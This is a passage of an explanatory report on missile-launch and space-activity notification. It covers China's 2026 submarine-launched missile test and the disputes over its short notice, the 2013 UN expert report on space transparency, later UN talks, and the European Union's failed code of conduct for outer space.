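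China restricted ships and aircraft around the test area beforehand. Its navigation warnings indicated two possible launches, the one that took place and another from the Bohai Sea, off northern China, whose path would have crossed Japan. Liang reports that China canceled the second launch, and Rodgers and colleagues found no clear reason why. Japan "strongly urged" China not to carry out the test or endanger Japanese airspace, although the missile China fired did not fly near Japan. The public warnings showed where there might be danger, but Japan could have known which flight to expect if it had received a direct notice giving the launch area and direction.

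### How much notice China gave

Most of the lead times below come from Rodgers and colleagues.

| Government | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Less than 24 hours | A few hours |
| Japan | Less than 24 hours, though Japan said it had no notice | A few hours |
| Australia | Less than 24 hours | About 23 hours |
| New Zealand | Less than 24 hours | "Hours", according to its foreign minister |

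On July 8, 2026, a US State Department official told Reuters that China's notice had come "only a few hours before the launch" and lacked sufficient detail (AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026). The official said China had fallen well short of the standards of the other four nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not specify what was missing from the notice, so outsiders can't judge the complaint about detail.

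Five weeks later, the American diplomat Victoria Nibarger said at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had failed to warn every country the test might affect, and that those it did notify had received "only two hours' notice at best". The quotation comes from an agency report that ChinaTechNews republished as *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). The joint statement she delivered at the same meeting does not contain the figure. Two hours is consistent with the earlier American complaint of a few hours' notice, but it cannot be true of every country notified if Australia had about 23 hours. Nibarger may have generalized from the notice given to the United States.

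If these times are right, China gave Australia, which is closer to the landing area, much more notice than it gave the United States. That makes sense if the notices were meant to keep ships and aircraft safe. But a notice meant to reduce nuclear risk should reach American crews at least as early, because they run the warning system most likely to mistake a Chinese missile for an attack.

A few hours' notice is enough if it goes straight to a warning center that is always staffed, but it leaves much less time to spare if it has to pass through an embassy and a foreign ministry. A dangerous misreading was unlikely in this case because China fired a single missile, away from the continental United States, after publishing warnings. The same notice would offer less protection during a crisis over Taiwan.

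The United States also has an intelligence reason to want earlier notice. The Washington Times (2026) reported that American units normally send collection ships toward a test after seeing the sea and air closure notices, and that earlier notice of the July launch could have helped them gather more data. Helping the United States gather that data is a downside for China, although Rodgers and colleagues write that there are "no downsides" to proper notice.

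### Objections from Pacific governments

Several Pacific governments objected to the test itself as well as the short notice. Australian Foreign Minister Penny Wong called it "destabilizing to the region" and complained that China's military buildup lacked transparency. According to Naval Technology, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said China had not followed the "standard procedure" of giving 48 hours' notice. The Philippine defense department condemned the test as a "reckless display of military power".

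New Zealand Foreign Minister Winston Peters pointed out that the missile had landed in the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone and said this went against the "object and intent" of the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created the zone. China had pledged in 1987 not to test nuclear weapons there, according to WNYC's *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific*. A missile with a dummy warhead is not a nuclear test, so Peters's case was stronger on the treaty's purpose than on its wording. He also said the region should not let such launches become routine.

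Solomon Islands Prime Minister Matthew Wale did not want "China, America, anybody" testing missiles in the Pacific islands. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr., called for a "united front" of island countries and took the test as a message that China could destroy any of their islands, according to a question put to China's Foreign Ministry at an August 18 press conference. Island Times (2026) reported that several island governments had taken a stronger public stance than usual against China, a key economic partner.

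An extra day or two of notice would meet Albanese's objection but not Wale's, because Wale opposes the tests themselves. It would also do little to address Whipps's objection if China intended the launch as a threat. Rodgers and colleagues suspect that the launch was partly a political signal. It came on the day Australia signed a defense treaty with Fiji, while the United States was leading a large naval exercise in the Pacific. The timing gives some support to their suspicion, but China said the test was routine and aimed at no country, and it also had technical reasons to test the missile.

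### China's defense of its conduct

China maintains that it did give notice. On July 7, Defense Ministry spokesperson Chen Xi said that notifying "relevant countries" in advance had shown the armed forces' openness and transparency. People's Daily Online's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026) reports that he also described the launch as part of annual training and consistent with international law and practice. The navy said the warhead landed within the designated waters. In Geneva, Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang said that China tests its ICBMs in a "safe, standardized and responsible manner" and had taken reasonable precautions to avoid harming other countries.

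China also denies that it was obliged to notify anyone. According to nonproliferation.eu, China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament dismissed the joint statement as political and said that China had given its notices voluntarily. He argued that neither those earlier notices nor the Hague Code committed China to giving more.

The legal argument is sound as far as the Code is concerned, since China never joined it, and giving two voluntary notices does not commit China to giving a third. But Rodgers and colleagues report that at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chinese diplomats cited the 2024 notice as evidence of transparency. Because China has sought diplomatic credit for giving notice, other governments have reason to expect more notices and to compare them.

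China's third complaint is that the United States applies a double standard. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States fires strategic missiles from submarines every year yet criticizes China's "normal missile launches". The US Navy tested four Trident missiles off Florida in September 2025, and Russia and India tested submarine-launched missiles later that year, according to ABC57's *China conducts rare submarine-launched ballistic missile test, angering Pacific neighbors*. China's complaint is a fair answer to anyone who objects to it testing at all, but the State Department's complaint was about notice.

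China also criticized American notices, and the American record gives some basis for this. The United States sent no notices through the Code until 2010, and then promised them for only "the majority" of its ICBM and SLBM launches. China can't read those notices unless it joins the Code and announces its own launches too.

### The joint statement of August 11, 2026

The United States initiated the joint statement, according to Latvia's Foreign Ministry (2026), and forty other governments supported it. The text, which Norway's mission in Geneva published, refers to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" without naming China. The 41 governments asked all relevant countries, and nuclear-weapon states in particular, to do the following:

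- commit to arrangements for notifying "affected states" of ICBM, SLBM and space launches;
- give that notice at least 24 hours in advance;
- include the generic class of the missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction;
- issue clear warnings to pilots and sailors, including for the areas where objects are expected to land.

They argued that regular notices do not constrain a country's military development or operations. They also promised to "hold accountable" any state that fell short, but did not say how.

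Liang correctly points out that the Code does not require 24 hours' notice, although its members have privately discussed and recommended that standard. Rodgers and colleagues mistakenly write that the Code does require it. The governments behind the joint statement were therefore asking China for a firmer deadline than the Code imposes on them. The critics of the July test did not agree on how much notice was normal, since Albanese spoke of 48 hours.

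The governments also did not define "affected states". In July the term could have covered the Philippines, which the missile probably crossed, the islands near its landing point, and the United States, whose crews had to interpret the launch. It is harder to say which countries a test that stays inside China affects, although a foreign satellite would still detect it. Liang reports that China often conducts such tests without notice. The request would also cover China's space launches, so to accept it China would have to do much more than improve its occasional notices of Pacific tests.

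All 41 governments that signed the statement already belong to the Code, and Indonesia also expressed support. Britain and France joined the United States in signing, but Russia did not. Among Pacific island states, only Palau and the Marshall Islands signed. Kiribati, Tuvalu and Solomon Islands did not, even though they are among the countries nearest the reported landing area. A government that wants all missile tests in the region to stop may see little use in a statement about how to announce them.

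### What a standing rule would add

The United States and China both say notice is useful. The disagreement over lead time looks easy to settle, because China has already agreed with Russia to give at least 24 hours' notice. The disagreement over what notices should contain may be manageable too. Notices under the agreement with Russia are in some ways more detailed than the 41 governments requested, since they include a missile's impact area.

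The harder problem is that China has no obligation to notify the United States, so it can choose whom to tell, and how much, each time it launches. Its notice to the United States in 2026 was apparently no better than the one in 2024, despite the earlier complaints. If China fires a missile without notice, American officers cannot conclude much from that, because China never promised to notify them. Under a standing rule, an unannounced launch would be a breach that officials could raise at once.

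Voluntary notice still has some value, because several governments knew about both Pacific tests in advance, which is more than they could expect for many tests inside China. But the United States has long wanted a regular arrangement. After the US and Chinese militaries concluded agreements on major military activities and on encounters at sea in 2014, the White House named a mechanism for announcing ballistic missile launches as a next priority, according to a press report on the US Indo-Pacific Command's website. Rodgers and colleagues add that the United States, Britain and France have been urging China to join the Hague Code since 2009. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a bilateral agreement to give 24 hours' notice and share the planned launch and impact locations, close to the 1988 US–Soviet model.

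### The planned memorandum on crisis communication

The two countries' armed forces stayed in contact despite the dispute. On July 28, three weeks after the submarine test, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith said at an event at China's embassy that this contact was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

In September President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, during which the two governments also agreed on the AI incident channel. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that a release issued after the visit announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The brief account does not mention missile launches.

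U.S. and Chinese officers and officials met in Washington on November 2–3. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed "additional channels" for managing crises. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that China's Defense Ministry said the talks dealt with avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions launch notices or a signed memorandum.

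On November 15 the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations. The two sides were trying to finish before a summit in Shenzhen. Their militaries met again in Shanghai on November 18–20, but those talks were about encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

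There is thus no public sign that the memorandum will cover launches. Better crisis communication would help American officers ask about a missile after detecting it, but a launch notice would reach them before the missile flew. The two governments could still use a new channel for launch notices later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

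## The 2013 UN expert report on transparency in outer space

In July 2013 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a list of ways for states to tell each other about launches and about satellites that later change course, break apart or fall back to Earth. A launch notice gives other governments little information about these later events, which can happen years after the rocket releases the satellite.

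### Why space needs more than launch notices

The UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013) reports that more than 60 states, consortia and other bodies then owned or operated over 1,000 working satellites. Two objects in low orbit can collide at more than 10 km per second, and the fragments endanger every satellite that crosses their path, whoever owns it. If an operator loses control of a satellite and says so, others may have time to move theirs.

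It is also hard to judge a satellite's purpose from its design. Raju (2026) points out in *Space security governance* that a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could also use it to damage a rival's satellite. The approach would look much the same in both cases. China, Russia and the United States have reportedly flown spacecraft close to those of their rivals increasingly often, and international law does not explicitly require them to give notice or keep a certain distance.

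Martinez (2026) argues in *Statement to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* that this dual-use problem makes mistrust worse in space than elsewhere. One country develops a repair satellite, another sees a possible weapon and builds something to counter it, and the first country then feels threatened. Governments have never agreed on what counts as a space weapon, so a treaty banning particular equipment is very hard to write. For instance, a ban on satellites that can grab other satellites would also stop companies from repairing satellites.

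Two cases from 2025 show that how others interpret one spacecraft's approach to another depends on what they know about it. In January China launched a spacecraft to test refueling in orbit and released little information about it. When the spacecraft maneuvered near another in June and November, American experts could only speculate about its mission. In September an American satellite approached a British military communications satellite, reportedly to inspect it. This was a joint operation, and the two governments called it a success.

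### Who wrote the report

The General Assembly asked for the study in resolution 65/68, and the Secretary-General set up the group in 2012. Its 15 experts came from Brazil, Chile, China, France, Italy, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Romania, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were diplomats or other officials, but the United Kingdom sent the chief engineer of its space agency. Victor Vasiliev, a Russian diplomat, chaired the group. It held three week-long meetings, in New York in July 2012, Geneva in April 2013 and New York in July 2013. The group adopted its report by consensus, so any member could have blocked it.

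In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States has long opposed it, arguing that it doesn't fully define a space weapon and has no strong means of verification. The European Union promoted a voluntary code of conduct instead.

The experts avoided this dispute by making every measure voluntary. Vasiliev (2015), in *TCBMs*, recalled that they sought practical proposals that "did not undermine sovereign rights or security of States". He added that many of the measures already existed in other agreements. States were to carry out the measures as far as practicable and in line with their own interests, so none of the three powers had to give up anything.

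The wording on future agreements also allowed for each side's proposal. The experts endorsed political commitments, such as a multilateral code of conduct, and said that voluntary measures could form a basis for considering legally binding ones. They agreed that confidence-building measures cannot replace the verification of arms control treaties, which was consistent with American objections to the draft treaty. According to the Stimson Center's *GGE Report on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space Activities*, China and Russia endorsed the idea of a space code for the first time, though they still did not support the European draft.

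### Information on policy, spending and orbits

The experts first recommended that states publish their space policies and strategies, including those on security, and describe their main research programs. They also recommended that states report their military space spending through the UN's existing system for military budgets. States may add explanations, such as the spending's share of the economy. The experts did not say how to count a satellite that serves both civilians and the armed forces, so two governments with similar programs could report very different sums.

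A second group of measures concerns objects in orbit. States should exchange basic orbital data, which describe an orbit's size, shape and tilt and let others calculate where a satellite will be. They should also register their satellites with the UN under the 1975 registration convention as soon as practicable, and make their national registers public.

This information gives context to later notices. If a government has already published a satellite's orbit and general function, other operators can recognize a change of course. But a register entry that reads "technology test" would not have ended the speculation about China's refueling spacecraft.

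### Notices to reduce risk

The notices are the part of the report most similar to the missile agreements. The experts described what should prompt each notice, but were much less specific about its contents and timing.

| Event | What to send | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of a space rocket | Notice of the launch and the rocket's mission | Before launch | Not specified |
| Possible close pass between two objects | Notice of the predicted pass | No deadline | Affected governments and private operators |
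| Planned maneuver that may endanger other states' satellites | Notice of the maneuver | "In a timely manner" | States it may affect |
| Uncontrolled re-entry that could cause serious damage or radioactive contamination | The prediction | "In a timely manner" | States it may affect, the UN Secretary-General and relevant international organizations |
| Emergency, such as a malfunction or loss of control | Notice of the event and the danger | "In a timely manner" | States it may affect |
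| Intentional break-up of a satellite or rocket stage | The plan, including steps to keep the debris in low orbits | Before the break-up, with no set lead time | States it may affect |

For launches, the experts cited the Hague Code as an example. They also asked for the rocket's mission, which the Code does not require in a notice.

A fixed deadline like the 24 hours in the 1988 US–Soviet agreement would not work for every event. Nobody can announce a malfunction a day in advance. Predictions of an uncontrolled re-entry are also rough until near the end. The satellite circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so an error of ten minutes in the predicted time moves the predicted location by about 4,500 km. A useful warning system would therefore send an early notice to many countries and update it several times as the list of threatened countries shrinks.

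The operator chooses the date of a planned maneuver or intentional break-up, so the experts could have set a minimum lead time for notice. Instead, they left it to each state to decide what is timely.

They also asked states to avoid intentional break-ups that create long-lasting debris. A state that considers a break-up necessary should carry it out at an altitude low enough to limit how long the fragments stay in orbit. Traces of air in low orbits slow the fragments until they fall, while debris much higher up can remain for centuries.

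The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to immediately report any phenomenon they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. The experts suggested that states also warn operators about natural events that could interfere with spacecraft.

### Visits and consultation

States may invite foreign experts to launch sites, which the Hague Code also mentions, and to flight control centers and the centers that track objects in space. The UN experts thought visits could help other states understand how a country runs its space activities, including military and dual-use ones, and so make sense of its notices. They also suggested demonstrations of rockets and other space technology, within the limits of export controls, and left it to the host to decide whether to invite anyone.

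The experts recommended regular consultations between diplomats, armed forces and scientists, partly to clear up "ambiguous situations". They cited Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as an existing basis for these, since it lets a state request consultations if it believes another state's planned activity could cause harmful interference. They also recommended that every state, international organization and company with a space program name a contact point.

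A contact point may be more useful when a spacecraft approaches a satellite than during a missile alert, because the approach can take days and the satellite's owner often has time to call and ask what the other spacecraft is doing. But the experts did not propose permanently staffed offices like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers or require anyone to answer.

### Testing a measure

The experts set three criteria for a good measure. First, it should be clear, practical and proven, meaning at least one state or other body has already shown it works. Second, others should be able to confirm that a state is carrying it out. Third, it should reduce the causes of mistrust and miscalculation. The experts use questions about who, what, why, when and how to test a measure against the first two criteria.

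Suppose a country plans to move an inspection satellite to within 20 km of another country's communications satellite, 36,000 km above the equator. The answers below show how the experts' questions apply to their own measure on planned maneuvers.

| Question | Carrying out the measure | Confirming it |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The state that is moving the satellite | States and companies that track satellites with telescopes or radar |
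| What? | Notice of the maneuver, with no required details | A change of orbit that matches the notice |
| Why? | The other operator can prevent a collision and is less likely to suspect an attack | A state that stays silent or gives false details risks exposure |
| When? | "In a timely manner" before the maneuver | After trackers have measured the new orbit |
| How? | Through any channel the two states use | By comparing the measured orbit with the notice |

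The measure is fairly easy to confirm. Outsiders noticed the Chinese maneuvers in June and November 2025 without help from China. However, tracking shows where a satellite went but not why, and many countries have no tracking equipment of their own. The start of a satellite's approach can also be less obvious than that of a missile launch, because the satellite can close the distance through several small changes of orbit.

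The answer to "what" is the weakest, because the measure covers only maneuvers that may endanger the *flight safety* of other satellites. The country in the example could say that 20 km is a safe distance and send nothing. The measure may therefore not cover the maneuver most likely to alarm another government. In June 2026, Martinez, who had been South Africa's expert in 2013, listed notice of close approaches as a separate possible measure. He also proposed that states promise not to approach other countries' satellites without coordinating first.

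### From the General Assembly to the Disarmament Commission

The General Assembly approved the report without a vote in resolution 68/50, which Vasiliev called the first consensus on the issue in decades. The experts had also suggested a joint meeting of the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and its Fourth Committee, which handles peaceful uses of space. The Assembly supported this in resolution 69/38, and the meeting took place in October 2015.

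In 2023 the UN Disarmament Commission, a body open to all member states, adopted recommendations on putting the 2013 measures into practice. The United Nations' *Concluding Substantive Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports* (2023) records that all members accepted the text. According to UNODA, these were the Commission's first consensus recommendations on any subject since 2017. The four-page text, whose title names the 2013 report, appears in the UN Disarmament Commission's *Report of the Disarmament Commission for 2023* (2023). The UN General Assembly welcomed the recommendations in resolution 78/52.

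It is harder to find out how many states follow the measures, because the experts did not propose an annual declaration like the Hague Code's. States report military spending through one UN system and register satellites through another, and many notices go directly between the governments or operators concerned. A count of registered satellites would not show whether their owners announce maneuvers.

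### UN space security groups since 2022

Other UN talks in these years went less smoothly. In late 2021 the First Committee voted 163 to 8, with nine abstentions, to create a working group on responsible behavior in space, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. Russia and China voted against it. Russia wanted to concentrate on preventing an arms race and objected to a broader discussion of space security.

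The group met in 2022 and 2023 but did not agree on a report. In October 2023 France told the UN General Assembly that one state had blocked it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes objections from a small minority of states, mainly Russia but also Iran, China, Venezuela and others. These accounts can both be true, since several states can object to a report that only one blocks.

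The group still brought some positions closer together. Project Ploughshares' *Recommendations by states from the Third Session of the UN OEWG* reports growing interest in rules on giving notice and consulting before approaching a foreign satellite. Such rules would have filled the gap in the 2013 measure on maneuvers.

A smaller group of government experts studying further steps to prevent an arms race in space did agree on a report in 2024. Martinez says their list of possible confidence-building measures draws on both the 2013 report and the Disarmament Commission's 2023 text.

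By then the General Assembly had approved two new working groups, one on responsible behavior and one on a legally binding agreement. Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge them. According to UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*, the single group replacing them is to meet for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028 and submit recommendations.

Its first session, in April 2025, stalled because states could not agree on an agenda or on whether to admit outside organizations. They held part of the session behind closed doors. Raju cites reports that Russia kept raising procedural objections while many other states wanted to move on. The group adopted an agenda in July 2025, and West and the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization, called the progress "cautious".

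The third session took place in Geneva on July 6–10, 2026. According to Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), many delegations spoke about sharing information as a way to build confidence, and several of them referred to the 2013 report.

Relations around the talks remain poor. In 2025 the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States objected to the resolution's mention of the Russian–Chinese draft treaty. The Secure World Foundation (2026) reported that the UN committee on peaceful uses of space could not agree on a report of its 2026 session, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027.

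### Has the voluntary list changed anything?

Vasiliev, the Russian diplomat who chaired the group, asked in 2015 whether the report would become "just another file in the archive". His worry was reasonable, because a state can ignore every measure without breaking a promise and can use phrases such as "to the greatest extent practicable" as an excuse. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile. The test left more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

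The report has had more influence on later negotiations. The 2023 recommendations, the 2024 list and the delegations that spoke in July 2026 all referred to it. Diplomats who propose notices for maneuvers or re-entries can start from a text that Russia, China and the United States have already accepted, which is a considerable advantage in talks where states spend a week arguing over an agenda. *Governance with Transparency and Confidence in the Sky* (Monserrat-Filho, 2014) quotes an assessment of the report as "a modest but important start". Thirteen years after its publication, however, diplomats are still discussing many of the same voluntary measures.

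According to Martinez, such a measure can become an international norm without a treaty if more states adopt it, follow it consistently and treat themselves as bound by it. Something like this may be happening with missile tests against satellites, since several states have pledged since 2022 not to carry out destructive ones. But those pledges came soon after the Russian test, which probably did more to prompt them than the 2013 report did.

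A dispute between China and the Philippines shows that a government can be dissatisfied with the notices it receives even after agreeing to a notification system. After debris from Chinese rockets landed in Philippine waters, the two countries agreed in January 2023 to set up a notification system for rocket launches. More debris fell, and in August 2025 the Philippine government asked for more active notice of where it would come down. China says it notifies other countries about re-entries and possible collisions. Both governments could be right if China's notices are too vague or too late to be useful, but the 2013 report sets no standard for judging whether notices are adequate.

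At the July 2026 session, the Philippines described reliable and timely notices as "inherent obligations" under the Outer Space Treaty's rule that states must act with due regard for others, according to the country's space agency (PhilSA, 2026). The 2013 experts had treated most such notices as voluntary.

The Secure World Foundation suggested using another article of the same treaty, Article XI, which asks states to inform the UN about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities. The UN then passes the information on to other countries. Governments could announce planned satellite approaches this way without negotiating a new agreement, and more countries would see the notice than if it appeared only on a national website. But Article XI requires states to share information only as far as is "feasible and practicable", so a government could still keep a maneuver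 secret.

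## The European Union's stalled code of conduct for outer space

When the UN experts endorsed the idea of a multilateral code of conduct in July 2013, the European Union (EU) had been promoting one for almost six years. Like the Hague Code, it would have been voluntary and open to all states. Delegates from 109 countries came to New York in July 2015 to negotiate the text but only discussed it, and the EU never opened the code for subscription.

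### Three versions of the text

The EU proposed a code of conduct in September 2007, after the UN had asked governments for ideas on building confidence in space. Eight months earlier, China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris. Meyer (2017), in *Dark Forces Awaken*, traces the proposal partly to concern about the return of such tests and partly to the EU's wish to show a concrete result of its common security policy.

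The Council of the European Union published the first text in *Council conclusions and draft Code of Conduct for outer space activities* (2008). After talks with countries that have space programs, it issued the *Revised Draft Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2010). The EU planned to adopt the code at a special diplomatic conference, as the founders of the Hague Code had done, instead of negotiating it in a UN body. Further consultations led to the European Union's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014).

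| Provision | 2008 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reasons for damaging a space object | Safety, reducing debris | Safety, reducing debris, self-defense | The same three, but with as little debris as practicable |
| Deliberate destruction that could leave long-lived debris | States refrain from it | States refrain from it | No separate promise |
| Notice before launches | No | Yes | Yes |
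| Notice of maneuvers | If they may bring satellites dangerously close | If they may bring satellites dangerously close | If they could endanger the flight of other states' satellites |
| Recipients of notices | Subscribing states that might be affected | Subscribing states that might be affected | Any state that might be affected |
| Regular meetings | Every two years | Every two years | Every year |

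The 2008 draft mentioned the right of self-defense as a general principle, but not as a reason for damaging a satellite. The EU added self-defense as a reason in 2010, after comments from the United States and others, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Backs Efforts to Draft Space Code*. The 2010 draft still included a separate promise, without exceptions, not to destroy satellites deliberately if this could leave long-lived debris. By 2014 the EU had replaced that promise with one to limit such debris from "routine space operations". The later text provided for more notices but had weaker limits on destroying satellites.

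### From Vienna to Luxembourg

The EU formally presented the draft to other governments in Vienna in June 2012. Wired-Gov's *EU launches negotiations on an International Code of Conduct* records 110 participants from more than 40 countries and a plan to begin substantive negotiations that October. But the EU's disarmament envoy, Bylica (2014), acknowledged in *International Code of Conduct* that the first comments were much more about the EU's way of working than about the text. Governments wanted a more open process.

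The EU therefore held three rounds of consultations that any state could attend. More than 140 experts from 61 states came to Kyiv in May 2013, and 66 countries and organizations took part in Bangkok that November. The last round was in Luxembourg in May 2014. More than 80 states attended at least one of the three, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/203* (2015).

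Many participants in Luxembourg wanted to start negotiating, but others were unconvinced. Bylica, who chaired the meeting, conceded that the draft "does not meet the concerns and expectations of all" (Farnsworth, *Fate of Space Code Remains Unclear*).

### What the 2014 draft asked of governments

The draft was not legally binding. It covered civil, commercial and military activities, and asked subscribing states to:

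- refrain from damaging or destroying space objects, apart from the three exceptions in the table;
- adopt procedures to reduce the risk of accidents, collisions and harmful interference with other states' peaceful space activities;
- limit long-lived debris and carry out the UN's 2007 guidelines on reducing it;
- notify states that an event in space might affect;
- share information each year about their space strategies, including those on security, and their main research programs;
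- consult when one state's activities might harm another's.

The notices covered risky maneuvers, predicted close passes, launches, collisions and break-ups, dangerous re-entries, and malfunctions that made a collision or dangerous re-entry much more likely. States were to send them "in a timely manner, to the greatest extent practicable". The draft set no lead times and did not specify what a launch notice should contain, so a government that already sent notices under the Hague Code would have had little to add. It required less for deliberate break-ups than the 2013 UN experts recommended, because it called for notice only of break-ups that had already happened.

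The draft's procedures were more ambitious. Suppose a government lost control of a satellite that might hit others. It could notify the countries at risk through diplomatic channels, or send one notice to a central point of contact, which would distribute it through an electronic database. A directly affected state that suspected a breach of the code could request consultations, and the two governments would have to hold them soon enough to deal with the danger. If the satellites collided, the subscribing states could decide by consensus to send experts to study what had happened. The experts' findings would be advisory and would depend on the information governments chose to provide.

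Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, considers these institutions the most innovative part of the draft. The Outer Space Treaty has no secretariat or regular meetings, and its 104 parties had never met when Meyer wrote.

### The meeting in New York

In February 2015 the EU set aside about €1.27 million for outreach and up to three negotiating meetings. It also circulated another version of the draft, dated May 2015. *Negotiations on International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, a preview by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, still described the July meeting as negotiations.

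On the opening day, July 27, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS countries) said in a joint statement that governments should negotiate such a code within the UN, under "a proper and unequivocal mandate" and without deadlines. They had made much the same demand at their summit a year earlier.

The participants then changed the agenda so that they would discuss, "in a non-negotiating mode", both the substance of a code and how to negotiate one (chair's summary by Marchisio, 2015, in *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*). The EU could have gone ahead with the willing states, but the code would then have lacked Russia, China and India, three of the most important space powers.

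The delegates discussed the text for five days but had no authority to change it. They agreed that a code could be useful and should be voluntary, but disagreed about self-defense and about which body should take over work on the code. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva, prefers binding treaties and had been deadlocked for years. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has the technical expertise, but it deals with civil uses. The General Assembly includes every UN member and can take up both civil and military uses. Marchisio concluded that a mandate from the Assembly had the most support.

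Bylica complained afterward that space safety could not be "held hostage to political or procedural considerations" (Farnsworth, *No End in Sight for Space Code*). But the EU did not ask the General Assembly for a mandate that autumn. In January 2016 Mallory Stewart, a US State Department official, called the process "unsuccessful" (Arms Control Today, *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'*, 2016).

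### Who had the right to write the code

The EU stayed outside the UN because its members and the United States wanted to avoid procedural fights over the code like those in the Conference on Disarmament (Farnsworth, 2014, *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code*). The Conference works by consensus and had failed for almost two decades to negotiate a treaty on material for nuclear weapons.

In public Bylica answered more diplomatically that the proposal cut across the responsibilities of several UN bodies, that the problem was urgent, and that the EU wanted to assist the UN, not replace it. Some in New York argued that the General Assembly had already supplied a mandate in resolution 69/38, which welcomed the 2013 expert report. That argument is weak, because the experts had endorsed codes of conduct in general and had not asked the EU to run negotiations on one.

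Brazil and India also complained that the EU had excluded them from the drafting. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center and a strong supporter of a space code, thought India was right to complain that it had not been a co-author. In 2012 the Indian analyst Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan warned that without a more inclusive process, the space code would end up like the Hague Code, with many important Asian countries outside it.

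Bylica answered that the 61 states in Kyiv compared well with the 74 members of the UN space committee at the time and the 15 countries on the UN expert group. But any of the 15 experts could have blocked the group's report, while the states in Kyiv and Bangkok could only comment on a draft that the EU would then revise itself. That draft was more than four years old by the time of the Kyiv meeting.

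### Self-defense and military satellites

Russia, China and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that the code's wording on self-defense would indirectly allow weapons in space. Krepon replied in *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) that the UN Charter already gives every country the right to self-defense.

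Russia and China were also inconsistent, because their own draft treaty preserved the right of self-defense. China had cited this as a point in the treaty's favor at the Conference on Disarmament, according to UN Geneva (2012). But the treaty would have banned weapons in space, whereas the code allowed them and named self-defense as an acceptable reason for destroying a satellite. A state could reasonably worry that this wording made such an attack seem more normal, even if it didn't change the law.

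The EU had made some effort to meet the objection. Unlike the 2008 draft, its 2014 draft placed the right of self-defense next to the duty to refrain from using force. Deleting the exception might have satisfied some critics but would have made the code harder for the United States to accept.

The same critics wanted the code to cover only peaceful uses of space. Bylica replied that rules on debris and collisions make sense only if they apply to every spacecraft, whatever it carries. This is a good argument, since a fragment of a military satellite can destroy a weather satellite as easily as any other debris. But it is a better argument for shared safety rules than for a clause on when a government may attack.

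Governments also did not agree on what "peaceful" meant. Stewart said that countries had accused others of turning entirely civil projects into weapons, and blamed the code's failure partly on the lack of agreed definitions.

### The rival treaty

Russia and China revised their 2008 draft treaty in June 2014, a few weeks after the Luxembourg meeting. China accepted voluntary measures as a supplement but told the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2015 that they could not replace a binding treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry went further in an undated statement, calling it "pointless" to address the safety of space activities without binding guarantees against weapons.

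Bylica presented the code as one step in a long process of developing international rules. But in 2012 Frank Rose of the US State Department called it "a pragmatic and responsible alternative" to the treaty proposed by Russia and China, which gave both countries reason to think that accepting the code would weaken the case for their treaty.

The BRICS countries have since softened their public position. In the Kazan Declaration of October 2024, their leaders called for a binding agreement but also said that voluntary confidence-building measures and widely accepted norms could help prevent an arms race in space.

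### Doubts in the US Congress

Republicans in Congress feared the code would restrict the United States too much. In February 2011, 37 Republican senators wrote to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton that the code could have "highly damaging implications" for military and intelligence programs, as The Washington Times (2011) reported. They asked in particular how it would affect space-based missile defenses.

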